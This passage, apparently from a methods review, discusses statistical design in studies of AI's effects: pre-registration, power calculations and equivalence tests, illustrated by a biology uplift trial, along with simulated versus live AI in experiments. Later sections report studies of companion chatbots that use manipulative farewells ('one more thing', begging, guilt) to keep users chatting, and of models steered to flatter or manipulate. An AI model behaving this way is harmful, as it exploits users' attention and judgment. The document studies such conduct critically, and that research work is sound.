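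Both p-values are also one-sided. Most of the other experiments use two-sided tests, which would roughly double these values, to about 0.12 and 0.05.

Pre-registration also leaves open the problem of multiple testing. Hong and colleagues registered four single-task comparisons as secondary outcomes and did not correct for their number, arguing that each task measures a different skill. This is reasonable for a reader who was already interested in cell culture, but most readers will notice that result because its p-value is the smallest of the four. The chance that at least one of four independent tests falls below 0.05 by luck is 19%. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which the cell culture result does not meet. The result is a good reason to test cell culture again, but it is too weak to establish that AI helped.

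The results most favorable to the AI group came from analyses that the researchers designed after seeing the data. They had registered a measure of partial progress, with one intermediate milestone for each task. On this measure, the AI group did better on three of the four later tasks and very slightly worse on the virus, but none of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.084). The researchers later divided the tasks into the 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on nearly all of them. The smaller steps may well be the better measure, since the milestones came late in each task and few people reached them. A future trial could test this by registering the smaller steps in advance.

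The pooled estimate of a 1.42-fold improvement is also post hoc, because Hong and colleagues decided to pool the tasks only once they knew how few people had succeeded. They chose among several statistical models by how well each predicted the data, not by how large an effect it gave, and the other models produced similar pooled estimates. This makes cherry-picking less likely. Their reassuring claim that the data probably rule out an improvement larger than 2.62-fold depends on the same post hoc model, so it calls for the same caution.

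The public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, leaves out some of these distinctions. It gives the team's "best estimate" that AI multiplies the average novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4, which matches the post hoc model's range for the core tasks. The registered analysis gives a wider range, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the summary makes the trial look more precise than it was. The summary also counts 16 of 17 steps instead of 21 of 22, which shows how much such a tally depends on how the work is divided.

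### Forecasts recorded before the result

Researchers can guard against hindsight bias by asking for predictions before anyone knows the result. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the Boston results came out: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

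| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help. The trial's designers did too, and they planned the study assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

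The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The forecasts are stronger evidence that the result was surprising than that superforecasters understand laboratories better than virologists.

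Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates, but in their data only 26 of the 65 did, while 30 left their estimates unchanged and nine raised them.

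Forecasters also said in advance what they would conclude from different results in a repeat of the trial. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Experts gave a similar estimate for a related question in an earlier survey by the same institute, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted certain safeguards.

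Such conditional forecasts constrain how people interpret the results, much as a registered plan constrains the analysis. People who have said in advance which result would worry them will find it harder to explain that result away. Righetti, who helped run the trial, found the predictions very useful as a point of reference.

The forecasters' risk estimates remain opinions, though. Nobody will be able to tell whether 0.3% or 0.2% was closer to the truth, because a year without an outbreak is likely under either estimate. The estimates were also much closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

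### What a registered plan cannot fix

Pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, which Vaccaro takes as early evidence that registration works. Vaccaro is probably right, but the comparison is observational. Researchers who register their plans may also be more careful in other ways, or may study questions where large effects are rarer.

Many plans are too vague to prevent much. A plan to "examine the effect of AI on well-being," for example, permits almost any analysis. Bakker and colleagues compared registrations on OSF and found that forms with detailed questions left researchers less freedom than open-ended forms did, but that neither kind closed every loophole.

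Even a precise plan only helps if someone compares it with the paper. Hong and colleagues disclosed their changes, as did Zhao and colleagues, who switched their main analysis in the trial of giving up AI. When researchers don't mention a change, a reader has to find the registration and check it against the paper line by line. This is harder with AsPredicted because, according to ZBW's *AsPredicted*, the site has no searchable directory, so readers need to get the link from the authors.

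Readers also can't use a private registry to find out which studies were never published. If a company registers 20 experiments on a product that has no effect and publishes only the one with a significant result, readers will see a pre-registered study with p below 0.05 and no sign of the other 19. The chance that at least one of the 20 will be significant is again 64%. Public registries help because anyone can count the studies that have no published result, and registered reports help more because the journal has already agreed to publish a null result. Neither helps much with work that companies keep secret for security reasons.

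Registration also does not protect against invented data or honest mistakes. Simonsohn writes in *The Only Platform for Documenting Results Provenance in Science* that registration shows which analyses researchers planned, but preventing fraud and error requires a record of how, when and where the data originated. He and his colleagues, who also run AsPredicted, launched a site called AsCollected for such records in 2025.

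Finally, researchers can follow a registered plan exactly and still test the wrong thing. The live-chat experiment on sycophancy had no neutral AI for comparison, and the trial of warning labels had no group that used a less flattering AI. Reviewers of a registered report might have caught these gaps, but nobody reviews the designs submitted to AsPredicted.

### When the participants are AI agents

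Some researchers now run behavioral experiments on AI models instead of people, for example to find out whether a model negotiates fairly. Vaccaro proposes pre-registering these experiments too, because running another version of the experiment takes seconds and costs pennies.

To show how design choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The versions differed in details such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented their agreement as proof that the finding was robust.

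Under Vaccaro's proposal, researchers would list every model and prompt they planned to test and report the results for all of them. They could still adapt the study, but only by rules set in advance, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

The economists John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning have objected that registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer stops people from searching for a result. Cheap experiments need some restraint, but a registered plan provides little if the researcher can run the whole experiment first and write the plan afterwards. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried, but this works only if they answer honestly.

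Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their prompts, their analysis and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model isn't available when they register, researchers can't tune their prompts to it beforehand. For the releases that Thomas and colleagues tracked, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

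They tested the idea on the peer reviews and on a similar task with food diaries, where the true effect was also zero. They counted a setup as "hacked" if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. In 17 of 23 such cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries, the false effect did not recur on the next model. In the pre-registered part of the study, it did not recur in six of seven cases. When they built a real effect into the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

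The three-point threshold is lenient. With 100 diaries, a false effect would have needed to reach about nine points to be statistically significant, so some of the "hacks" were probably noise that would have disappeared anyway. About a quarter of all setups in the diary task exceeded the threshold, so a setup picked at random would have failed on the next model about as often as one picked because it had worked before. Tuning a prompt to the current model gave researchers almost no advantage on the next one, as the method requires.

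Researchers can't recruit participants again for every new model, but they could register a scoring prompt, save the participants' conversations and wait for the next model to score them. The batching trick would have failed this test. On the next model to give valid answers, the same batches of peer reviews produced no AI-written reviews.

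## How many participants are enough, and what does a null result mean?

A registered plan has to state a sample size, so Hong and colleagues had to choose theirs before they knew how many novices would succeed in the Boston laboratory. They aimed for about 75 people in each group and got 76 and 77, but the trial turned out to be too small to answer its main question well.

### Sample size for success rates

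Suppose that a share p₁ of people succeed without AI and a share p₂ succeed with it, and that each group has n people. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, one person's result has a variance of p(1−p). Averaging over n people divides the variance by n, and the variances of two separate groups add up. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated difference typically lies from the true one, is therefore:

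SE = √([p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ n)

A result is statistically significant if the estimated difference is larger than z_α standard errors. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645, because luck alone produces a larger difference only 5% of the time. If AI does help, the estimates scatter around the true difference instead of around zero. Statistical power is the probability that the estimate then clears the threshold. For 90% power, the true difference must lie another 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, so that only one estimate in ten falls short. This second distance is z_β, and for 80% power it is 0.84. The true difference must therefore equal (z_α + z_β) × SE, and solving for n gives:

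n per group = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A stricter threshold or higher power increases the first term. The term in square brackets is the noise from individual luck. The difference in the denominator matters most because it is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Detecting the same relative increase takes more participants when successes are rare. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, researchers need 62 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40%, but almost 900 to detect a doubling from 2% to 4%.

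### Why 75 per group was too few

For the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed (18.8% and 40.4%), 90% power and a one-sided 5% test, the calculation is:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 72

A common variant of the formula, which uses a slightly different standard error for the significance threshold, gives 75, the number in the paper. The arithmetic was fine, but the success rates came from assumptions about each task that proved far too optimistic:

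| Task | Assumed, without AI | Actual, without AI | Assumed, with AI | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

The planners predicted the success rate on the cell task without AI almost exactly. They overestimated success on the other two tasks by a factor of three or more, and the errors compounded because the main outcome required success at all three. The forecasters were less optimistic, but their median predictions of 12% and 27% would have required about 115 people per group. If those predictions had been right, the trial would have had roughly 77% power.

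The actual success rate without AI was 6.6%. Doubling the odds of success would raise it to about 12.4%, and detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 315 people per group, four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. The formula gives similar results, 34% and 67%. So if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would have had about a two in three chance of failing to detect it.

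Researchers often calculate power after a study from the effect they observed, but this adds no information because the result depends only on the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating power for hypothetical effects, using the control group's observed success rate. They suggest running larger pilot studies, to get a realistic success rate before fixing the sample size, and giving participants more time to finish.

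### Sample size for averages

Most of the sycophancy experiments compare average ratings. For these, the same reasoning leads to a simpler formula, in which d is Cohen's d:

n per group = 2(z_α + z_β)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The 16 comes from a two-sided 5% test (z_α = 1.96) with 80% power. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 64 people per group, as does Lakens (2014). Raising the power to 99% would require 148 people per group.

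The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With that many people in two equal groups, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.54 or larger. OpenAI's first biology experiment compared 25 experts with 25 other experts, enough to detect a d of 0.8. With 800 people, researchers can detect a d of 0.2.

In the preprint of their sycophancy experiments, Cheng and colleagues write that they recruited 800 people for the live chat to detect effects of d ≥ 0.1. By the formula, detecting a d of 0.1 would take 3,200 people, and 800 people give only 29% power. They may have meant Cohen's f, which is half as large as d for two equal groups, since detecting an f of 0.1 takes almost exactly 800 people. The main text of the version in *Science* gives no such target.

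The slip does little damage to the main findings. The drop in willingness to repair a relationship corresponds to a d of about 0.26. The sample size matters more for Cheng and colleagues' claim that almost anyone can be susceptible to flattery, which they base partly on finding that few personal traits changed its effect. Kelly and colleagues warn that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. If flattery had a d of 0.39 in one half of the participants and 0.13 in the other, the live chat experiment would have failed to detect this threefold difference more often than not.

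### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study is likely to miss a modest effect, and if it finds one, it will probably overstate it. With 55 people per group, an estimated d is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.37 in either direction. If the true d is 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 1.85 times the true effect.

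Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating two risks for any planned study. A type M (magnitude) error is the factor by which significant results overstate the true effect on average, and a type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. These are the figures for some invented cases with two equal groups:

| True d | Participants | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
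|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 8% | 0.46 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 18% | 0.48 | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 110 | 75% | 0.58 | almost none |
| 0.2 | 800 | 81% | 0.22 | almost none |

With 110 participants, significant results look much the same whether the true effect is 0.1 or 0.5, so a reader who sees only significant results learns little about the size of the effect.

The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks may have overstated the effect on loneliness. It found a drop of 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), which implies a standard error of about 0.046. A measured drop smaller than about 0.09 would not have been statistically significant. If the true drop were 0.05, significant results would overstate it by a factor of 2.3 on average.

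But nobody knows whether the true drop is 0.05. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) objects to this kind of reasoning. An estimate can exaggerate an effect whose true size is known from better evidence, but this doesn't show that low power makes a particular result exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin themselves call finding a plausible effect size the largest challenge in these calculations. Lakens (2025) was surprised to read that Gelman would not use the method in practice and sees its value as mainly "rhetorical", for thinking about designs and reported results.

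The calculation seems best used as a reason to distrust a striking result from a small study, but it can't supply a corrected number. It also describes what happens when people select results for being significant. If researchers reported the estimate from every study, including those with null results, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. Registered reports help for this reason, as does pooling all the studies on a question.

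Exaggerated effect sizes also mislead researchers planning the next study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. For two equal groups, these correspond to a d of about 0.52 and 0.20. A researcher who trusted the original figure would recruit 120 people, but would need almost 800 if the replication figure is right.

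The same caution applies to the Boston trial's most promising task, keeping cells alive. If the true rates were the observed 55% and 69%, repeating that comparison with 80% power would take about 157 people per group. Because this was the most striking of several comparisons, the true difference is probably smaller, and detecting it would take more people.

### Reading a null result

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the treatment has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish these cases because it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

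In the Boston trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The planners had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.15, and the forecasters' medians implied a factor of 2.25. Both figures lie inside the interval, so on the ratio scale the trial did not rule out the expected benefit.

The result is more informative in percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, and a standard method gives a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The planners had expected a gain of 21.6 points and the forecasters a gain of 15, and the trial rules out both. AI might still have doubled a novice's chance of success, but only because that chance was small to begin with.

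The second interval is more useful for estimating risk, because the expected number of additional attackers depends on how many percentage points AI adds. The trial's rates may not match those outside the laboratory, however. The ratio may be a better guide to what would happen if the work became easier and the base rate rose. Multiplying a base rate of 6.6% by 2.62 adds about 11 percentage points, while multiplying a base rate of 30% by the same factor adds almost 49.

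### Testing for the absence of a meaningful effect

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need a different test, called an equivalence test. They decide in advance on a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out benefits larger than the margin and one to rule out harms larger than it. They can do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin in both directions. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering such tests whenever researchers expect a small effect or none. The trial of warning labels used similar reasoning, with a margin of d = 0.15.

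A safety question often needs only one of the two tests, because the concern is that AI makes novices better at tasks such as producing viruses. The upper end of the 90% interval for the Boston trial is about 5 percentage points, so the trial would have passed the test with a margin of 10 points and failed it with a margin of 3. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to find a benefit and didn't register a margin, so anyone choosing one now could pick it to get the result they preferred.

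If AI truly made no difference and the base rate were 6.6%, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power would need these numbers:

| Largest acceptable gain | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 305 |
| 2 percentage points | about 1,900 |
| 1 percentage point | about 7,600 |

A gain of one percentage point might still matter when millions of people have access to a model. No laboratory trial is likely to enroll 15,200 people, so evidence about gains this small has to come partly from other methods, such as more sensitive measures of progress or trials of experts.

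Equivalence tests also remove an incentive to run small trials. If a company may release a model whenever a trial finds no significant effect, it can improve its chances of release by recruiting fewer people. If it has to show that the effect is below a margin, a small trial will usually fail because its confidence interval will be too wide.

### Missed harms and false alarms

A test can raise a false alarm about a harmless model or miss a harmful one. The conventional settings, a 5% significance level and 80% power, allow a miss rate of 20%, four times the false alarm rate. This makes sense for a scientist who wants to avoid publishing false discoveries, but it is an odd default for checking whether a model helps people make weapons.

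Let h be the probability that the model is harmful, α the false alarm rate and β the miss rate. The expected cost of relying on the test is:

(1 − h) × α × cost of a false alarm + h × β × cost of a miss

In an invented example based on a trial the size of Boston's, there is a 10% chance that the model triples novices' odds of success and a 90% chance that it does nothing. Losses are measured in units of one false alarm.

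| Significance level (one-sided) | Miss rate | Expected cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | Expected cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 68% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.28 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the strictest of the three thresholds is slightly better than the conventional one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the loosest threshold is best, even though it wrongly flags one in five harmless models.

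A false alarm may lead a company to delay a useful model or add filters that block legitimate biologists, and people who hear too many false warnings start to ignore them. But a false alarm is usually easier to correct than a miss, because the company can run another trial while it holds the model back, whereas nobody has a reason to test again after a miss.

### The case for p < 0.005

The argument for Kelly and colleagues' threshold of 0.005 rests on how often researchers test effects that don't exist. Suppose they test 1,100 possible effects, of which only 100 are real. With 80% power they detect 80 of the real ones, and at the 0.05 level they get 50 false positives, so 38% of their significant results are wrong. At the 0.005 level, with enough extra participants to keep 80% power, they get only five false positives, or 6% of their significant results.

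With a stricter significance threshold, a two-sided test needs about 70% more participants to keep its power at 80%. A one-sided test needs almost 90% more, as in a calculation by Johnson, quoted by Lakens, where the number rises from 69 to 130. With that larger increase, detecting a doubling of the odds in the Boston trial would take about 595 people per group instead of 315. If researchers tighten a two-sided test without recruiting more people, its power falls from 80% to 50%, so they miss half of the real effects instead of a fifth.

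Kelly and colleagues advise researchers who lack better information to plan for a d of 0.3 to 0.4. At their threshold, that requires 330 to 590 participants in total, three to five times the median in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. They allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also want researchers to treat p-values as a continuum and call evidence "suggestive" or "strong" rather than significant or not.

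The stricter threshold helps more when the effect was implausible to begin with. If half of the tested effects are real, only 6% of significant results are wrong even at the 0.05 level. If only one in 11 is real, it takes the stricter threshold to get the same 6%. A surprising claim about how chatbots change people's personalities is probably one of the implausible ones, but the claim that a better model helps novices with biology is not, since every group of forecasters expected it to help.

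Kelly and colleagues propose calling a result with a p-value of 0.03 "suggestive". This does no harm as long as the people deciding on a release don't take "suggestive" to mean "safe".

Recruiting more people can reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other. With 315 people per group, the trial in the invented example would miss a tripling of the odds only 5% of the time, even at the strict 0.005 level. At the Boston trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial of 630 people would cost about $7.8 million. The actual total would probably be somewhat lower, because some costs, such as designing the tasks, don't grow with the number of participants.

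## Do results from simulated AI responses hold for real AI?

Many experiments on how people respond to AI don't use a working AI. Participants read an invented chat, hear recorded answers, or type messages to a researcher posing as a machine. Other experiments use a working model but give it hidden instructions to flatter or manipulate people more than an ordinary chatbot would. Recruiting more participants makes the estimates from these experiments more precise, but it doesn't make the responses participants see more like an ordinary chatbot's.

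### Six designs, from an imagined chat to a real product

The table starts with the designs furthest from ordinary use.

| Design | What researchers control | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined scenario | The situation and every word of the reply | The user's own stake, and any conversation |
| Screenshot of a chat | Every word and the look of the interface | The user's own stake, and the chance to answer back |
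| Scripted answers labeled as AI | The content, accuracy and timing of each answer | Belief that the AI is real, and adaptation to the user |
| Hidden human operator | What the AI appears able to do | Belief that the AI is real, and the mistakes typical of real models |
| Working model steered by a prompt | The model's general behavior, but not its exact words | A realistic rate and strength of the behavior |
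| Unmodified product | Who gets access | Knowledge of which feature caused the effect |

Researchers call a design with a hidden operator a Wizard of Oz experiment. *On LLM Wizards* (Fang, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) explains that it lets designers see how people would use a technology before anyone has built it.

Simulating an AI's responses can change an experiment's results. Participants who doubt that the AI is real may respond to what they think the researchers want. Participants who only imagine a quarrel with a friend don't risk losing the friend. A real chatbot might back down or find a better argument when a participant objects, but a script can't react. Researchers who make every reply manipulative also can't measure how often real replies are manipulative.

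The order is only approximate. A screenshot can show a genuine reply from a popular product, while a live chat can use a prompt that makes the model behave in ways no company would want. The chat then has a more realistic format than the screenshot, but the strength of the AI's behavior is less realistic.

### Reading a chat and having one

Researchers had a practical reason to use screenshots. Schuetzler, Grimshaw and Giboney recall in *Should Vignettes Be Used to Study Human-Chatbot Interaction?* (2024) that building a capable chatbot used to take months, but language models have cut this to hours. Many studies of robots and virtual characters have also done without live interaction. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) covers 53 studies of trust and near-human appearance, and only 11 of them put participants in front of a physical robot or a virtual character in real time.

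Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Vignettes or Bots*, compared participants who judged a vignette, a sample chat they took no part in, with participants who talked to a working chatbot. The researchers also varied cues of humanness, such as a human name and a typing indicator. These cues significantly raised perceived anthropomorphism, the impression that the chatbot has human qualities, among participants who saw the vignette, but had no detectable effect among those who talked to the chatbot.

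One likely reason is that people reading a short sample chat have little other information, so a human name may be one of the features they notice most. But someone who has just exchanged several messages with a chatbot can judge it by what it wrote.

A significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, however. Let V be the average rating among people who saw the vignette and L the average among those who had a live chat, with 1 for a chatbot with the cue and 0 for one without. The quantity to test is:

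(V₁ − V₀) − (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose the cue raised ratings by 0.5 points in the vignette and 0.2 points in the live chat, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first effect would be statistically significant. But the difference between them would be 0.3, with a standard error of 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is a good reason to distrust vignettes about names and typing indicators, but it is weaker evidence that such cues never matter in conversation.

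A chatbot's words may matter more than how human it looks. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery reduced people's willingness to make amends in both imagined disputes and live chats, but the effect was less than half as large in live chats.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used both kinds of design to study what happens when people say goodbye to a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. In a pre-registered live experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of six scripted messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

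In a separate pre-registered experiment, the researchers recruited 1,186 people and analyzed the answers of 1,137. These participants only imagined using an app from a fictional company. They read a one-line farewell and the chatbot's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The replies were the same as in the live experiment, except that the control message was more neutral.

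| Reply to the farewell | Time spent after it, live chat | Intention to quit, imagined app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 70 |

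De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the "one more thing" message is especially attractive to companies because it keeps people chatting longest without provoking a backlash. This conclusion combines behavior in a live chat with opinions about an imaginary one. The people who gave those opinions only read the message and never found out what the one more thing was. A user who stays to find out and hears nothing interesting may be more annoyed than they were. They did rate the message as significantly more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, which suggests they noticed the tactic.

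Responses to the imagined app are reasonable evidence of which messages look most objectionable to people with no attachment to the chatbot, but poor evidence of how many users would leave. The average intention to quit was 46 out of 100 even after a neutral goodbye, perhaps because many participants had no wish to use such an app. The researchers could have asked the same questions in the live experiment, where participants had at least spent 15 minutes with the chatbot.

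The live experiment supports a firmer conclusion, because the researchers recorded time and messages instead of asking about intentions. A second live experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" message worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. But participants said goodbye because the researchers had instructed them to, not for reasons of their own. They also spent some of the extra time trying to leave again. In about 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person clearly said again that they wanted to go.

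### Scripted AI and the dispute over deception

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI can sway moral judgments. They randomly assigned 165 people to four groups, each of which answered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers. The other two groups heard a supposed AI, which was actually a hidden operator playing recordings of a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the voice only stated its choice, and for the other, it added a sentence or two of reasons. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the voice or the six people gave an answer that most people would consider wrong.

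The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the one that didn't (d = 0.80). Its influence did not differ significantly from the human majority's (p = 0.60), and Venerina and colleagues describe the two as functionally equivalent. That claim is too strong for a study with about 41 people per group. The human majority and the AI with reasons differed by 0.11 on the researchers' index of conformity. The averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.33, so this difference could still be as large as the one between the AI with reasons and the AI without them.

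The index is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues write that it measures distance from "predicted" answers derived from the group that answered alone. They count closeness to those answers as conformity, but giving answers close to those of people who heard no advice would normally indicate independence.

Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. On the video call, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed participants' minds, while the human majority mostly changed what participants said aloud. The comparison shows that few people hid their opinion from the AI, but not that the change would last.

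The experiment supports the claim that a moral verdict with reasons sways people more than a bare verdict when they think both come from an AI. It can't show how much a real chatbot sways people, because participants couldn't question the voice and a real chatbot would not follow a script that is objectionable two thirds of the time. Live conversation could strengthen or weaken the effect, since a model can tailor its arguments and a user can find flaws in them. In later interviews, one participant called the AI a "soulless machine" and another guessed that it was not fully trained yet, so at least some participants seem to have believed they were hearing an AI.

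In *The AI behind the curtain*, Collins (2026) thinks researchers rely on such belief too readily. He separates synthetic AI, where no AI exists, from misrepresented AI, where one exists but researchers describe it falsely. His example of synthetic AI is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which participants tried to make meals lower in carbohydrates. A simulated adviser identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. The researchers said they simulated the adviser instead of training a model so that they could control how often it erred and in what way.

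In a 2022 experiment on anchoring to an AI's suggestions, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that their model was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which this was true. Its actual accuracy was 70.8% on the full training data and 66.5% on new data. In the main part of the experiment, where the researchers deliberately reversed some of the model's predictions, its advice was right only 58.3% of the time.

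Collins objects that people who followed this advice may have been sensible rather than biased. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone should defer to an adviser who is right 85% of the time, but not to one who is right 58% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap between the AI's stated and actual accuracy as realistic, because models often do worse on new data than in testing. If so, the experiment is a fair test of misplaced trust, but the participants' mistake would come from false information about the AI, not from flawed reasoning.

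Collins gives two reasons why economists object to deception. The first is that suspicion changes how participants behave within an experiment. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, participants who suspected a trick went along with the group less often. The second is that deception harms other researchers. People on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk take part in many studies, and each time they learn that a study misled them, they have more reason to doubt the next one.

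If 30% of participants see through a fake AI and ignore it, a true effect of 0.50 would be measured as 0.35. Excluding these participants afterwards can bias the comparison, as dropouts can, because the treatment may have caused their doubt. For example, a robotic voice that defends an outrageous choice could arouse more suspicion than one that says something sensible.

Researchers can at least measure suspicion. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI impersonated a person in a group game without the other players being told. The researchers asked afterwards whether anyone had suspected an AI, and only then revealed that one had been playing. The order matters because many people, once told, will say they knew all along.

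Researchers defend simulated responses on several grounds. One is that everyone in a group sees the same words. When a live model writes a new response for each person, the responses differ in length, tone and quality, which adds noise and can hide which feature caused the effect.

Researchers also simulate AI responses to control how often errors occur. If a model is wrong once in 100 answers, a participant would need to ask 100 questions, on average, to see one mistake, which is too many for a study of how people handle mistakes. But scripted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones real models make, so they are a poor guide to how many real errors people would catch.

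Researchers can now get both advantages without simulating an AI, by saving a real AI's answers and choosing which to show. In their first study of human judges, Recchia and colleagues fixed how many wrong answers each person saw, but the mistakes were ones a real AI had made. They could not have correctly claimed that the selection showed the model's usual accuracy, which is the mistake Rastogi and colleagues made.

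Safety is a stronger reason to use scripted responses. A real model instructed to manipulate people could write something far worse than its designers intended, whereas a script contains only what an ethics committee has read. A middle course is to test the model first, as Fang and colleagues did. They had GPT-4 play the hidden operator in 131 conversations with simulated users and checked the messages for toxic language and other faults before letting it talk to people.

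In some experiments, the treatment is a false belief about AI. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers falsely told participants that an AI was supporting them in a standard computer pointing task. The belief raised participants' expectations but not their performance. If the AI support had been real, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the belief from the effect of the technology. They pre-registered the study, told participants the truth at the end and gave them another chance to withdraw their consent.

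Studies that use a live model can still deceive participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in which participants could spend part of a bonus on charities, investment funds or food supplements that the researchers had invented. In the political experiments, the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look the charities up. Exposing participants to real losses would have been more informative but unethical. Deception seems hardest to defend when researchers could use real, honestly labeled AI answers instead.

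### What a steered model shows about a deployed one

When researchers prompt a model to misbehave, they learn what the behavior does to people when it occurs. To estimate its effect in ordinary use, they also need to know how often it occurs. In the simplest case:

average effect per conversation = share of conversations with the behavior × effect when it occurs

Unusually, De Freitas and colleagues provide figures for both parts. They sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. They also measured how often users say goodbye, and found that they did so in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot.

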